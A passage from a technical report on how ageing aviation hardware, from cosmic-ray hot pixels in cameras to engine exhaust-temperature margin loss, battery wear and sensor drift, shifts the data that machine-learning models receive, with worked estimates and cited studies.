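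Sensors developed new hot pixels even on the shelf. Theuwissen ruled out the cover glass, the ceramic package, the adhesives and the storage foam as causes, and found that 3 mm of lead shielding did not help. He then varied the exposure to cosmic rays:

- Two return flights between Amsterdam and Tokyo, several months apart, gave very similar results. Each involved about 24 hours in the air and produced as many new hot pixels as roughly 100 days on the shelf.
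- A return voyage to Japan by ship took 80 days and produced no such increase. Strong hot pixels were even slightly rarer than on the shelf, perhaps because the ship went around South Africa, through latitudes where the Earth's magnetic field gives more protection.
- Three months at the Jungfraujoch laboratory in Switzerland, at 3,450 metres, raised the rate almost tenfold for strong hot pixels and about fivefold for weak ones.
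- Storage 250 metres underground cut the rate of strong hot pixels by a factor of 10 to 1,000 but barely changed the rate of weak ones.

The underground result suggests a second cause for the weak defects. Theuwissen attributes them to slow changes where the silicon meets its oxide layer, and these changes would continue without radiation.

To identify the particle responsible for the strong defects, he compared the measured increases with the calculated increase in each kind of particle:

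| | Mountain, relative to Bree | Aircraft, relative to Bree |
|---|---|---|
| New hot pixels (measured) | about 10 | about 100 |
| Neutrons | 9 | 118 |
| Protons and pions | 20 | 616 |
| Electrons | 26 | 1,171 |
| Muons | 2 | 4 |

Only neutrons match both measurements. This argument is indirect, but Theuwissen, Horemans and Nampoothiri later exposed sensors to a neutron beam and corroborated the sea-level results (*Ageing effects on image sensors due to terrestrial cosmic radiation*, 2011). In *How We Test for Defective Pixels*, the camera maker Teledyne reports that bright defects generally arise after manufacture, particularly during shipping and handling, and attributes them to cosmic radiation.

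Hot pixels are not always permanent. Theuwissen (2008), *Influence of Terrestrial Cosmic Rays on the Reliability of CCD Image Sensors—Part 2*, reported them in both CCD and CMOS sensors, but found that their stability depended strongly on the temperature at which the sensors had been stored or heated. Two aircraft with the same flight hours might therefore carry different numbers of hot pixels if one is based in a hotter climate.

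### From flight hours to years of ageing

An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year spends 125 days in the air. If each of those days ages its cameras as much as 100 days at sea level, they accumulate 12,500 days, or about 34 years, of sea-level ageing each year. Over 25 years of service, that comes to about 850 years.

This conversion assumes that Theuwissen's CCD result applies to the aircraft's sensors, that the aircraft spends all its flight time near 33,000 feet, and that it flies at high latitudes, as on the route between Amsterdam and Tokyo. The experiment could not separate the effect of altitude from that of latitude. Cameras on an airliner flying short equatorial routes would age more slowly, because the aircraft would spend more of each flight climbing and descending and the Earth's magnetic field would give it more protection.

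Flight has only a small effect on camera ageing in a light aircraft. Suppose the aircraft flies 300 hours a year, or 12.5 days, all at the height of the Jungfraujoch laboratory. At ten times the sea-level rate, those flights age the camera as much as 125 days at sea level. Over a calendar year, the camera then accumulates about a year and a third of sea-level ageing, most of it while parked.

### How pixel size and gain affect the count

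Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2013), in *Empirical formula for rates of hot pixel defects*, counted defects in cameras ranging from phones to large professional models. For CMOS sensors, the number of new hot pixels per square millimetre per year follows

D ∝ S^−3.07 × ISO^0.5

where S is the width of a pixel. Halving the pixel width therefore multiplies the defects in a given area by about 8. That area also holds four times as many pixels, so each pixel is only about twice as likely to fail. For CCDs the exponents are −2.25 and 0.69, and halving the width multiplies the defects by about 5.

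Higher gain makes weaker defects bright enough to count without doing extra damage to the silicon, so D is a rate of visible defects rather than of neutron hits.

Meneses gives a later fit with more phone cameras, in which S is in micrometres:

D = 10^−1.12 × S^−3.15 × ISO^0.522

A camera with 2,448 by 2,048 pixels, each 3.45 micrometres wide, has a sensor area of about 60 mm². At ISO 800, the formula gives three new hot pixels a year on the ground. Multiplying by 34 gives about 100 a year on the airliner and about 2,500 over 25 years, or 0.05% of the pixels. At ISO 100, the total would be about a third of that.

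This estimate is rough. It applies a multiplier measured on CCDs to a formula for CMOS sensors, and the tests behind the formula included exposures of up to several seconds, far longer than a camera needs in daylight. The formula's predictions also vary. *Image degradation from hot pixel defects with pixel size shrinkage* (Chapman, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) predicts that a 360 mm² sensor with 4-micrometre pixels will develop 128 hot pixels in 1.4 years at ISO 6400 and in 3.2 years at ISO 3200. If the defect rate depended on the square root of ISO, halving the ISO would increase the time only from 1.4 to 2 years. Meneses's constants give nearly 4 years at ISO 6400. An uncertainty of a factor of two or three seems realistic even before accounting for altitude.

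Some pixels also fail in other ways. *Characterization of the GIGAPYX-4600 CMOS visible image sensor* (2026) reports 65 defective pixels on one present-day image sensor: 24 were hot or cold, 17 had abnormal gain (a scale-factor error), and 24 had noisy responses or readouts. A flickering pixel is harder to find than one that is always bright because it may look normal in a single test image.

### How one bad pixel becomes many

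Most colour cameras put a red, green or blue filter over each pixel, so each pixel measures only one colour. Software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels in a step called demosaicing, which treats a hot pixel's reading as real light.

Bilinear interpolation, the simplest method, fills in each missing colour value with the average of the nearest pixels that measured that colour. Meneses worked through the case of a saturated red pixel on a black background. The four pixels beside it each receive half its brightness and the four diagonal neighbours a quarter, so the defect covers nine pixels. The total added light is four times the original error, since 1 + 4 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 4. A green defect covers five pixels and adds twice the original error. More elaborate methods are not necessarily better, and one that Meneses tested spread the defect over 36 pixels.

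JPEG compression can then spread the enlarged defect further. JPEG divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards fine detail within each. If the defect lies across the corner where four blocks meet, it can alter all 256 of their pixels. Meneses found that medium compression turned a bright orange spot into a dull patch across four blocks.

Two hot pixels close together do more damage than two far apart. Chapman and colleagues calculate that a 20-megapixel camera with 128 hot pixels has a 4% chance of having two within the same 5-by-5 square. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of hot pixels, so a camera with ten times as many would have about four such pairs on average.

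A black-and-white camera that sends uncompressed images to the model avoids all this spreading. An aircraft designer can choose such a camera, but a developer whose model uses stored colour video may not have that option.

### Windows, lenses and mounts

Rain, sand and cleaning gradually scratch the window in front of an aircraft camera, and sunlight and moisture can make a plastic window hazy. Haze blocks some light from the scene and scatters stray light across the image. Suppose a white runway marking has a pixel value of 200 and the asphalt 80, on a scale of 0 to 255. A hazy window that removes 10% of the light and adds a glow of 40 changes these values to 220 and 112. In the measurement equation, s = −0.1 and b = 40. Contrast, the difference between the two values divided by their sum, falls from 0.43 to 0.33. The glow depends on where the Sun is, so the same window may look clear when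 the aircraft lands in the opposite direction.

Dirt on the outer window is far out of focus and usually dims a broad, soft-edged patch of the image. A particle on the sensor casts a much sharper shadow. *Impact of Blemish Artefacts on Object Detection Models in Autonomous Driving* (Augustine, Schwab and colleagues, 2024) notes that such shadows can partly or completely hide an object in a car camera's image. The paper addresses dust trapped in the factory, but vibration in service might also shake particles loose inside the housing, where wiping the window will not remove them.

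Lenses can also move out of focus. Pandey, Kühn and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect of age-induced defocus on object detection performance*, name ageing and temperature changes as causes of defocus in car cameras. At an aperture of f/2, moving the sensor only 10 micrometres from the focal plane turns each point of light into a disc 5 micrometres across, wider than one pixel in the example above.

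A worn bracket, a hard landing or an imprecise replacement can turn the camera slightly. An error of 0.1 degrees shifts the apparent position of an object sideways by about 5 metres at 3 km, and by half a metre at 300 metres. The image stays sharp, so checks of image quality would not reveal the problem.

The effect of the mount error on the estimated position depends on the software. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a typical landing system. A neural network finds points such as the runway's corners in the image, and a geometric solver compares them with the runway's known coordinates to calculate the aircraft's position. If the solver also calculates which way the camera points, it can attribute most of a small rotation to the camera's direction and still get the position nearly right. If it takes the direction from the inertial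 unit and assumes the mount is perfectly aligned, the full 5 metres appears as a position error, even if the neural network finds every corner correctly.

### What degraded images do to neural networks

Most experiments degrade clean images artificially because researchers lack datasets from cameras that have spent decades on aircraft. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed aviation test in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They trained a small runway detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, first clean and then with five kinds of corruption at three strengths. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, reported a false one or drew its box too inaccurately. The error rate on clean images was 20%.

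| Corruption | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixel noise | 32% | 60% | 82% |
| Defocus | 25% | 42% | 62% |
| Frosted blur | 27% | 39% | 41% |
| Brightness | 28% | 45% | 61% |
| Fog | 24% | 26% | 29% |

Frosted blur probably best matches a scratched window, and fog probably best matches uniform haze. If so, losing contrast matters much less than losing sharp edges, at least at these strengths. The strengths do not correspond to years of service, and the simulated noise affects every pixel, whereas only a few pixels become hot. The detector was trained only on clean synthetic images, so a network trained on degraded ones as well might do better. Dario and colleagues also tested monitors that reject suspicious images, and the one based on overall image properties missed most of the errors under medium frosted blur.

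Noise also matters in taxiing. TaxiNet is an experimental neural network that uses a camera on the right wing to estimate how far an aircraft is from the runway centreline and how far its heading deviates from it. A simple controller uses those two estimates to steer. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

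*SAVER* (2024) simulated a Cessna taxiing 100 metres with random noise in every image pixel, starting 5 metres off the centreline and pointing 10 degrees away from it. The analysis could not confirm at least a 90% likelihood that the aircraft would end within 1 metre of the centreline. That noise changes from frame to frame, so some of its effect averages out as the aircraft moves, but a hot pixel stays in the same place, and any error it causes could persist.

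A crooked camera mount could also make TaxiNet steer the aircraft off-centre. *SAVER* gives the steering angle as −0.74p − 0.44θ, where p is the offset in metres and θ the heading error in degrees. If the mount makes the heading estimate 1 degree too high but leaves the offset estimate correct, the two terms cancel when the aircraft is 0.6 metres to one side of the centreline. The aircraft would then taxi parallel to the line, using up 40% of Boeing's margin. No experiment appears to have tested a misaligned TaxiNet camera, but the system is sensitive to camera geometry. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), the simulated aircraft left the runway from some starting points near the edge. The paper traced this failure to the camera's position on the wing, which gives it different views of the two sides of the runway.

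The evidence on brightness is mixed. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) used a mathematical solver to check whether any disturbance up to a given size could change a network's answer. Brightness changes had little effect on the number of images for which the solver could prove the answer would stay the same, but noise reduced that number sharply. Dario and colleagues, however, found that large brightness changes tripled the error rate. The studies differ in the size of the disturbances and in the task, since naming an object demands less precision than drawing a box around a distant runway.

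None of these aviation tests used isolated defective pixels, so the nearest evidence comes from cars. In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) added up to 500 black pixels to street images and tested six object detectors on them. In the worst case, average precision, a combined score for finding cars and avoiding false alarms, fell from 88% to 84%. Five hundred pixels is about 0.1% of each image's roughly 465,000, twice the 25-year estimate for the airliner. Most scratches and dirt also did little harm, although the worst scratch pattern cut the same detector's score to 60%. Strong blur, ice and condensation were much more damaging.

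Ceccarelli and Secci also tested a self-driving program in a simulator, with 150 runs for each fault. It had 4 collisions with clean images and 5 with a single black pixel. The results with 200 black pixels, 0.3% of its small image, are harder to interpret. The researchers call the program robust to this fault, but later cite its collisions as evidence that faults with small visual effects can change its decisions. The program had trained on images with missing pixels, which may have helped it.

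In *KS(conf)* (2018), having 1% of pixels stuck at black or white was enough to measurably shift most image classifiers' confidence scores. That proportion is about twenty times the airliner estimate.

Taken at face value, these results suggest that a few thousand hot pixels would hardly affect a network that detects large objects. Traffic detection is different because a damaged pixel can resemble a distant aircraft. *AirTrack* (2022) describes a system that detected a Cessna less than 15 pixels wide in a 2,448 by 2,048 pixel image, and the same aircraft would appear even smaller at longer range. Demosaicing increases the resemblance by spreading a hot pixel over nine pixels.

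A detector cannot always use motion to tell a hot pixel from an aircraft. When the camera's own aircraft flies straight, another aircraft on a collision course stays at a constant bearing, so it barely moves in the image, and a hot pixel does not move at all. AirTrack aligns successive frames to remove the camera's motion. When the camera turns, this alignment would make a hot pixel seem to move against the background, as real traffic can. These effects follow from the geometry, but nobody appears to have measured how often they cause false alarms.

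### Correcting defective pixels

Cameras can hide most isolated defects. Allied Vision's *Sensor Warranty Terms* describe the usual method, which replaces a defective pixel's value with the average of its nearest neighbours. Users of the company's cameras that lack this feature have to buy or write the software. The replacement is nearly perfect in smooth areas such as sky or asphalt, which is a strong argument that hot pixels need not cause problems in a well-maintained system.

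The correction requires a list of defective pixels. *FixPix* (2023) points out that a list made in the factory misses every defect that appears later. After a year on the airliner in the example, such a list would miss about 100 defective pixels. Some cameras can therefore search for hot pixels while they run. IDS's *Adaptive hot pixel correction* offers a mode that searches once and uses the resulting list until the next search, which saves computing time but misses defects that appear in between.

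A search for hot pixels during flight can flag a distant aircraft or runway light as a defect, because it typically selects pixels that differ sharply from their neighbours. A threshold low enough to catch weak hot pixels may also erase real objects. Searching with the lens covered while the aircraft is parked avoids this problem, provided the exposure, gain and temperature are high enough to reveal the defects that would appear in flight.

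Neighbour averaging also fails when defects are close together. Suppose a hot pixel should read 40 and three of its four neighbours do, but the fourth is an undetected hot pixel at 255. The average is 94, so the corrected pixel is still too bright, and the undetected one beside it stays at 255. Faults in the readout electronics can leave a whole row or column dead or saturated, as *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) describes. Averaging across a dead column can restore a plausible background, but it cannot recover a distant aircraft whose image falls entirely within that column.

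## How engine, battery and airframe wear changes the data

Engine wear changes x in the measurement equation, so even a perfect thermocouple gives different readings as the engine ages. Engineers track this wear mainly through exhaust gas temperature (EGT). As the engine wears, its EGT margin shrinks. This margin is the gap between the engine's EGT limit and the EGT it would reach at full take-off thrust on a hot day.

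### Why a worn engine runs hotter

A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and expands the hot gas through turbines, which drive the compressor and the fan. Dust, salt and oil stick to the compressor blades and roughen them, which is called fouling. Sand and grit erode the blades and change their shape. Blade tips also wear down by rubbing against the casing, and gas leaks through the wider gap without doing useful work. According to Turbomachinery Magazine, washing can partly reverse fouling, but changes in blade shape and tip gap typically last until the parts are repaired.

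All of this wear makes the engine burn more fuel for the same thrust. Suppose a perfect compressor would heat the air by 400 °C. A real one heats it by 471 °C at 85% efficiency and by 476 °C at 84%. With that drop in efficiency, the turbine must supply about 1.2% more power to the compressor, which requires hotter gas and therefore more fuel. A leaking turbine has the same effect, because it extracts less work from gas at a given temperature.

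On many engines, the controller adjusts the fuel to hold a chosen fan speed, which serves as a measure of thrust. The recorded fan speed therefore looks the same on a new engine and a worn one, and the wear appears in exhaust temperature and fuel flow instead. An autopilot similarly keeps the recorded altitude steady while an altimeter drifts.

### How fast the margin shrinks

The trade magazine Aircraft Commerce (2008) collected figures from airlines and workshops for the CFM56-7B, the engine of the Boeing 737 Next Generation. A cycle is one flight, and all temperatures are in °C:

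| Version | Thrust (lb) | Margin when new | Loss in first 1,000 cycles | Loss per later 1,000 cycles | Margin after shop visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -7B20 | 20,600 | 125–130 | 8–12 | 2.5–4 | 88–104 |
| -7B24 | 24,200 | 100 | 11–15 | 4–6 | 70–80 |
| -7B27 | 27,300 | 55–60 | 11–15 | 4–6 | 40–45 |

Engines lose performance fastest in their first 1,000 cycles, because new blade tips and seals rub until wear opens some clearance. Botez and Lasne (2024) therefore use separate terms for early and long-term deterioration in their engine model. A model trained only on data from an engine's first months would overestimate the rate of decline in later years by a factor of roughly two to five.

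These aircraft typically make about 1,600 flights a year, so a -7B24 past its first year loses roughly 6 to 10 °C of temperature margin annually. It could use up its margin in about 11 years, but workshops remove many of the lower-thrust engines sooner because rotating parts reach their legal life limits or hardware deteriorates.

Two engines on the same aircraft can be in very different condition. After an Airbus A321 had compressor stalls (breakdowns of the airflow through the compressor) while climbing, the U.S. Department of Transportation published an airworthiness directive for its engine type. The directive is meant to prevent aircraft from flying with two engines that have each lost more than 80 °C of temperature margin, but it allows one such engine to fly beside a fresh one. A model that treats a large temperature difference between the left and right engines as a fault would therefore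 need data on each engine's history.

### Washing and overhaul

Maintenance lowers the temperatures again in steps. Hutter (2006), in *Engine Deterioration and Maintenance Actions*, reported for GE that washing an engine's core recovered 5 to 15 °C of margin, and that regular washing saved about 1.3% of fuel. Aviation Week's *Regular Engine Wash Plan For Sustainable MRO* cites a German Aerospace Center study that put the temperature rise from dirt at up to 10 °C in an unwashed engine. One wash can therefore reverse a year or more of temperature rise in a -7B24, but only the part caused by dirt.

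Lim, Kwon and Lee, in *Effect of Aero-Engine Washing on Turbine Gas Temperature Margin*, found a statistically significant change in turbine gas temperature margin after washing the engines of six S-70 helicopters. Washing has a small drawback, as their laboratory tests indicated that chloride and sulphate left by the washing water could increase corrosion.

An overhaul causes a much larger step. Workshops typically recover about 75% of a new engine's margin, according to Aviation Week's *Engine MROs Seek Improved EGT Margins*. For a -7B24 with no margin left, that lowers take-off temperature by about 75 °C between one flight and the next. The recovery varies, and an earlier issue of Aircraft Commerce gives the CFM56-5C4 a margin of only 35 °C after its first overhaul, against 65 °C when new. By contrast, the Portuguese workshop TAP told the magazine in 2008 that it often returned high-thrust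 CFM56-7Bs with more margin than they had when new, which is hard to reconcile with the table.

Upgraded parts can also shift the data. Tech56, a set of improved components for the CFM56-7B, adds about 10 °C of margin, and airlines that phased it in flew a mix of upgraded and older engines. A model trained on the older standard would treat an upgraded engine as an older one that had just had an effective wash.

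### Seven readings and seventeen unknowns

Engineers work backwards from the readings to the wear with a linear gas-path model, which describes small changes from a reference engine under the same flight conditions:

y = Hh + b + v

Here y lists the changes in the sensor readings, and h lists the changes in the engine's health parameters. Each entry in the matrix H is the change in one reading caused by a 1% change in one health parameter. b lists the sensor biases, and v is the noise.

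Simon and Garg (2010), in *Optimal Tuner Selection for Kalman Filter-Based Aircraft Engine Performance Estimation*, use a NASA model of an airliner engine with ten health parameters: the efficiency and flow capacity (how much gas a component passes) of the fan, two compressors and two turbines. The engine has only seven sensors, which measure two shaft speeds, two pressures and three temperatures. Their version of the equation omits the sensor bias b and still has three more unknowns than readings. If each sensor can also have a bias, there are seventeen unknowns, and infinitely many combinations of wear and bias fit the data exactly.

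### A 10 °C rise with two explanations

A smaller example shows how a second sensor helps. Suppose that a 1% loss of turbine efficiency raises the exhaust temperature by 10 °C and fuel flow by 1% at the same fan speed. The numbers are illustrative, but of a realistic size. If h is the turbine's loss in percent and b the thermocouple's bias, then without noise

- change in temperature = 10h + b
- change in fuel flow = h

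The exhaust temperature has risen by 10 °C. On its own, this could be 1% of turbine wear, a 10 °C bias or any mixture of the two. Fuel flow settles the matter, because an engine that really runs hotter for the same thrust has to burn more fuel:

| Temperature | Fuel flow | Turbine wear | Thermocouple bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 °C | +1% | 1% | none |
| +10 °C | no change | none | +10 °C |
| +10 °C | +0.5% | 0.5% | +5 °C |

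The result depends on the accuracy of the fuel-flow meter, because a 0.3% error in fuel flow causes a 3 °C error in the estimated bias. If the meter has drifted by 1%, an unworn engine with a bad thermocouple gives exactly the readings in the table's first row.

A second kind of wear also makes the cause ambiguous again. Suppose a 1% loss of compressor efficiency raises the temperature by 6 °C and fuel flow by 1%. If the temperature reading rises by 8 °C and fuel flow by 1%, the cause could be a 0.5% efficiency loss in each component, or a 1% loss in the compressor and a thermocouple that reads 2 °C high.

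### How a Kalman filter mistakes bias for wear

Engineers usually estimate engine health with a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate and corrects it with each new set of readings. The filter predicts the readings from its current estimate of h and subtracts the prediction from the measurements to get the residual. It then multiplies the residual by the gain, a set of weights that gives noisier sensors less influence, and adds the result to the estimate.

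A filter with no term for sensor bias has to account for a thermocouple error with its other terms. In the second row of the table, the thermocouple reads 10 °C high and the engine is unworn. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2 °C in temperature and 0.2% in fuel flow. If turbine wear is the filter's only unknown, its estimate wrongly settles at 0.5%, but the residuals remain at +5 °C and −0.5%. Each is 2.5 standard deviations, so an engineer can see that the model does not fit the readings.

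Now let the filter estimate compressor wear as well. It can match both readings perfectly with a turbine that has lost 2.5% and a compressor that has gained 2.5%:

- temperature: 10 × 2.5 − 6 × 2.5 = 10 °C
- fuel flow: 2.5 − 2.5 = 0

The residuals vanish and the estimate is further from the truth than before. Adding unknowns made the filter fit better and diagnose worse.

*Evaluation of an Enhanced Bank of Kalman Filters for In-Flight Aircraft Engine* (Kobayashi and Simon, 2004) found the same behaviour in a simulated airliner engine. The filter used seven sensors and adjusted six health parameters. When certain sensors were faulty, it shifted those parameters until the residual was small, so a check on the residual alone missed the fault.

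These filters use physical engine models rather than machine learning, but the same ambiguity would affect a neural network because it comes from the data. If wear and sensor bias produce identical readings, the network cannot use those readings to determine the cause. It would probably predict whichever cause was more common in its training examples.

### The published remedies

In 2004, Kobayashi and Simon addressed this by checking the size of the health estimates as well as the residuals. In the example above, the squares of the estimates, +2.5% and −2.5%, sum to 12.5, while 1% of real turbine wear gives 1. They combined this check with seven more filters, each excluding a different sensor. If one sensor is faulty, only the filter that excludes it still fits the rest of the data.

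In 3,000 simulated sudden faults in engine components and actuators, the combination never misclassified a fault as a sensor failure. Without the filter that adjusts health parameters, about one fault in ten was misclassified this way. The combination was much less sensitive to small sensor biases. The smallest error it could attribute to the temperature sensor near the exhaust was 2.3 to 3.2% of the reading at maximum power, depending on the power setting. If that reading is an absolute temperature of about 1,100 K, the smallest error is 25 to 35 °C, so the system would miss the 10 °C bias in the example. The method also assumes that only one sensor fails at a time, but old sensors may drift together.

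A monitoring program that detects faults by comparing an engine with a fixed reference will raise false alarms as the engine wears, unless the reference is updated. *Integration of On-Line and Off-Line Diagnostic Algorithms for Aircraft Engine Health Management* (Kobayashi and Simon, 2007) simulated an engine that wore gradually over 300 samples, taken a few flights or days apart. With a fixed reference, normal wear set off the fault alarm at around the 30th sample. When a second program on the ground estimated the wear after flights and passed it to the monitoring program, the alarm signals stayed nearly flat for the engine's whole life.

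The ground program had the usual shortage of sensors, and its first estimates of flow capacity in the fan and low-pressure turbine moved in the opposite direction to the true values. Kobayashi and Simon therefore added a rule that wear can only get worse, which would also exclude the compressor that gains 2.5% in the example. The rule has to be lifted after every wash or overhaul, because engine health then improves. Even with the rule, errors in the fan and low-pressure turbine estimates grew over time. The alarms still worked because the estimated health values reproduced the sensor readings, whether or not those values were correct.

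That success could make sensor drift harder to detect. The ground program treats sensor error as random noise, so if a thermocouple drifted by a few degrees a year, the program would probably record the drift as wear in the updated reference. The monitoring program would then compare a drifted reading with a reference that had drifted too. The system in the 2007 study had a related limitation. It could not detect any bias in the engine's inlet-pressure sensor because it used that sensor to correct both the measured and predicted pressures, so the error cancelled in the residual.

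Because engines have too few sensors to estimate all ten health parameters, engineers commonly estimate seven and ignore the other three, whose effects then "smear" onto the seven estimates. Simon and Garg instead used a computer search to find the seven weighted mixtures of all ten parameters that gave the smallest average error across a fleet. In simulation, the typical error in estimated thrust fell from 2.1% to 0.9%, and the error in the estimated temperature at the last turbine's exit fell from about 13 °C to 6 °C. Simon and Armstrong later extended the approach so that the same filter could also diagnose faults.

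Neither better mixtures nor quieter sensors can supply the missing information. When Simon and Garg cut the sensor noise to a twentieth of its original level, the predicted squared error in the ten health parameters fell only from 16.1 to 12.1. Almost all the remaining error came from having too few sensors. Their method also requires knowledge of how wear varies across the fleet, and the tests included no sensor biases.

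Kobayashi and Simon suggest in their 2007 paper that readings from several operating conditions would help. The same wear changes the readings differently at high and low power, so each condition adds equations without adding health parameters. A constant bias would add one unknown per sensor however many conditions the engineer used, but a bias that varied with temperature would add more.

### When a faulty sensor changes the engine

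A sensor error can change how the engine runs if the controller acts on that sensor's readings. The examples so far have assumed no such effect, which is reasonable for a thermocouple used only for monitoring. In the 2004 simulations, a bias in the core-speed sensor or the compressor-inlet temperature sensor made the controller move the variable stator vanes, a set of adjustable blades, far from their normal position, so the engine itself ran differently. Kobayashi and Simon had to redesign two filters to allow for this, and at the highest power settings the system still misclassified a core-speed sensor error as a mechanical fault.

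In *Lessons Learned from Aircraft Component Failure Prediction using Full Flight Sensor Data*, Wang, Puigh and colleagues at Boeing describe failure-prediction models that the company built for many airlines. They warn that a component may behave differently after months on the ground, new control software, or the replacement of a related part, such as a temperature sensor in its control loop. They recommend finding the dates of such events before training a model, because the model may otherwise learn to treat a routine sensor replacement as a symptom of failure.

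### Batteries

An ageing battery loses capacity, and its internal resistance rises. Both changes affect estimates of the charge that remains, in opposite directions.

A cell's voltage under load is roughly its resting voltage minus current times resistance. Suppose a half-charged cell rests at 3.7 V and supplies 10 A. Its voltage under load is 3.5 V when it is new and has a resistance of 20 milliohms, but drops to 3.4 V once years of use have raised the resistance to 30 milliohms. If the resting voltage falls by 0.1 V for every 10% of charge lost, a model trained on new cells would estimate the charge at 40% instead of 50%. In the earlier notation, p(y|z) has changed, because the same voltage and current now correspond to a different charge.

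Counting the charge drawn from the cell gives the opposite error, which can leave the pilot with less energy than the display indicates. A new 3 Ah cell that has supplied 1.5 Ah is half full. Once its capacity has faded to 2.4 Ah, supplying the same 1.5 Ah leaves only 0.9 Ah, or 37.5%, but a counter that still assumes 3 Ah shows 50%.

Drift in the current sensor can look like battery wear. If the sensor reads 5% low, a full discharge of 3 Ah registers as 2.85 Ah, and a healthy cell appears to have lost 5% of its capacity.

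Resistance has the largest effect when the load is high, which on an electric vertical take-off and landing (eVTOL) aircraft means during take-off and landing. In the typical flight described in *A Lightweight Transfer Learning-Based State-of-Health Monitoring with Application to Lithium-ion Batteries* (2025), the voltage falls quickly to 3.68 V during take-off, recovers and then declines slowly in cruise, and drops steeply again on landing, when the least charge remains. In the same paper, cells aged at widely different rates under five sets of working conditions, which included temperature, cruise duration and charging current.

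Much of the research on learned battery models for these aircraft uses one public data set by Bills and colleagues, in which 22 lithium-ion cells went through repeated take-off, cruise and landing profiles. *nBMS, a Neuromorphic Battery Management System with a Silicon-Validated Spiking State-of-Charge Core* (2026) tests a learned charge estimator on up to 300 cycles per cell from this data set, spread evenly over the cell's life, so the training data includes old cells as well as new ones. The paper's robustness test adds random noise that averages zero to the inputs, which does not represent the steady offset of an aged current sensor.

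In *Impact of Physics-Informed Features on Neural Network Complexity for Li-ion Battery Voltage* (2026), a simple circuit model predicts the cell's voltage, and a neural network learns the remaining error, with the number of cycles as an input to account for age. The network was trained on four cells and tested on the 600th cycle of a fifth. Cycle number is a useful guide to age if other cells wear like the training cells, but the widely different ageing rates in the 2025 paper suggest that it can mislead. Both papers give their models information about ageing, so neither shows how badly a model trained only on fresh cells would do on old ones.

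Labelled data is also scarce for small drones. *Machine Learning-Based Battery State-of-health Prediction for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Predictive Maintenance* (Xie, 2026) estimates a battery's remaining capacity from voltage, current and throttle. Xie measured the true capacity only at every tenth experiment. Drones use many types of battery with little data for each, so Xie transferred what a model had learned from one type to another.

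### Propellers, actuators and airframes

A worn propeller can make a healthy drone battery look old. Thrust is roughly proportional to the square of a propeller's speed, so if chipped or eroded blades produce 10% less thrust at a given speed, they must turn about 5% faster to hold the drone up. If wear has not reduced their drag at a given speed, they need about 17% more power. Throttle and current both rise, and the higher current lowers the battery's voltage, so all three inputs to a model like Xie's change even though the battery's condition is the same.

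The same wear would reduce the thrust that a learned flight controller gets from a given propeller speed. If the controller commands the speed at which new propellers kept the drone in a hover, a 10% loss of thrust makes the drone accelerate downwards at about 1 metre per second squared. Feedback from the motion sensors should correct most of this within a fraction of a second. If only one of four propellers were worn, the drone would also tilt. These figures come from propeller physics, not from tests of a learned controller.

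The hydraulic actuators that move control surfaces slow down when worn seals let fluid leak past the piston. Worn joints add free play, so the surface may sit slightly away from the position that the actuator's sensor reports. Baldo (2026), in *An Industrial PHM Framework Aimed at Condition-Based Maintenance and Fleet Management*, tried to track such deterioration in the actuators that move the horizontal tail of a jet trainer, using only records from a fleet in service. Aircraft recorders often omit the signals needed for this or sample them too slowly. The framework groups flights by mission type, because a change in how pilots use an aircraft alters the loads on its actuators and can resemble a change in their health.

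Airframe wear can resemble engine wear. Dents, patches and badly fitting panels increase drag, and an aircraft with 1% more drag needs 1% more thrust to hold its speed. Fuel flow rises by roughly 1% even though the engines haven't changed. A model that compares fuel flow at the same airspeed would count the rise as engine wear. If it compares fuel flow at the same fan speed, as in the gas-path example, the extra drag has little effect on the result.

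## How a slow input error becomes a wrong output

A sensor error of a few degrees or a few feet can ruin one model's output and barely change another's, depending on how sensitive each model is to that input.

### The first-order rule

A model's gradient, written ∇f, lists the slope of its output with respect to each input. For a small input error e,

f(z + e) ≈ f(z) + ∇f(z) · e

The output error is roughly the sum, over all inputs, of each input's error times the output's slope with respect to that input. These slopes can differ greatly. For example, the runway detector described in the section on cameras was far more sensitive to pixel noise than to fog.

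Suppose a model estimates how many more flights (cycles) an engine can make before removal, and the estimate falls by 15 cycles for every extra °C of exhaust temperature. If the thermocouple drifts upwards by 2 °C a year, the error in the estimate grows by 30 cycles a year. After five years, the airline removes the engine 150 flights too early, which is about five weeks of flying at 1,600 flights a year.

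If the thermocouple drifts downwards instead, the model overestimates the engine's remaining life by 150 flights. The CFM56-7B24 in the previous section runs 6 to 10 °C hotter each year, so this drift would hide between a fifth and a third of its wear. The low reading keeps a worn engine in service, and only some other check will reveal the problem. A high reading wastes money, but the workshop may notice that the parts are in better condition than expected.

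A slope of 15 cycles per °C is mild. A model that divided the remaining temperature margin by a typical loss of 5 °C per 1,000 flights would have a slope of 200, and the same drift of 2 °C a year would lower its estimate of remaining life by 400 cycles a year. Using the trend in temperature rather than its level removes a constant bias but not a drift. At 1,600 flights a year, the drift adds 1.25 °C per 1,000 flights, which makes wear appear 25% faster than it is.

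### Where the rule fails

The rule applies to smooth outputs, but maintenance and flight decisions often depend on a threshold. Suppose an airline schedules a removal when the estimate drops below 500 cycles, and the estimates across its fleet are spread evenly from 0 to 5,000. An error of 150 cycles changes the decision for only 3% of the engines. A test that checks whether small input changes alter the decision will therefore nearly always find no sensitivity.

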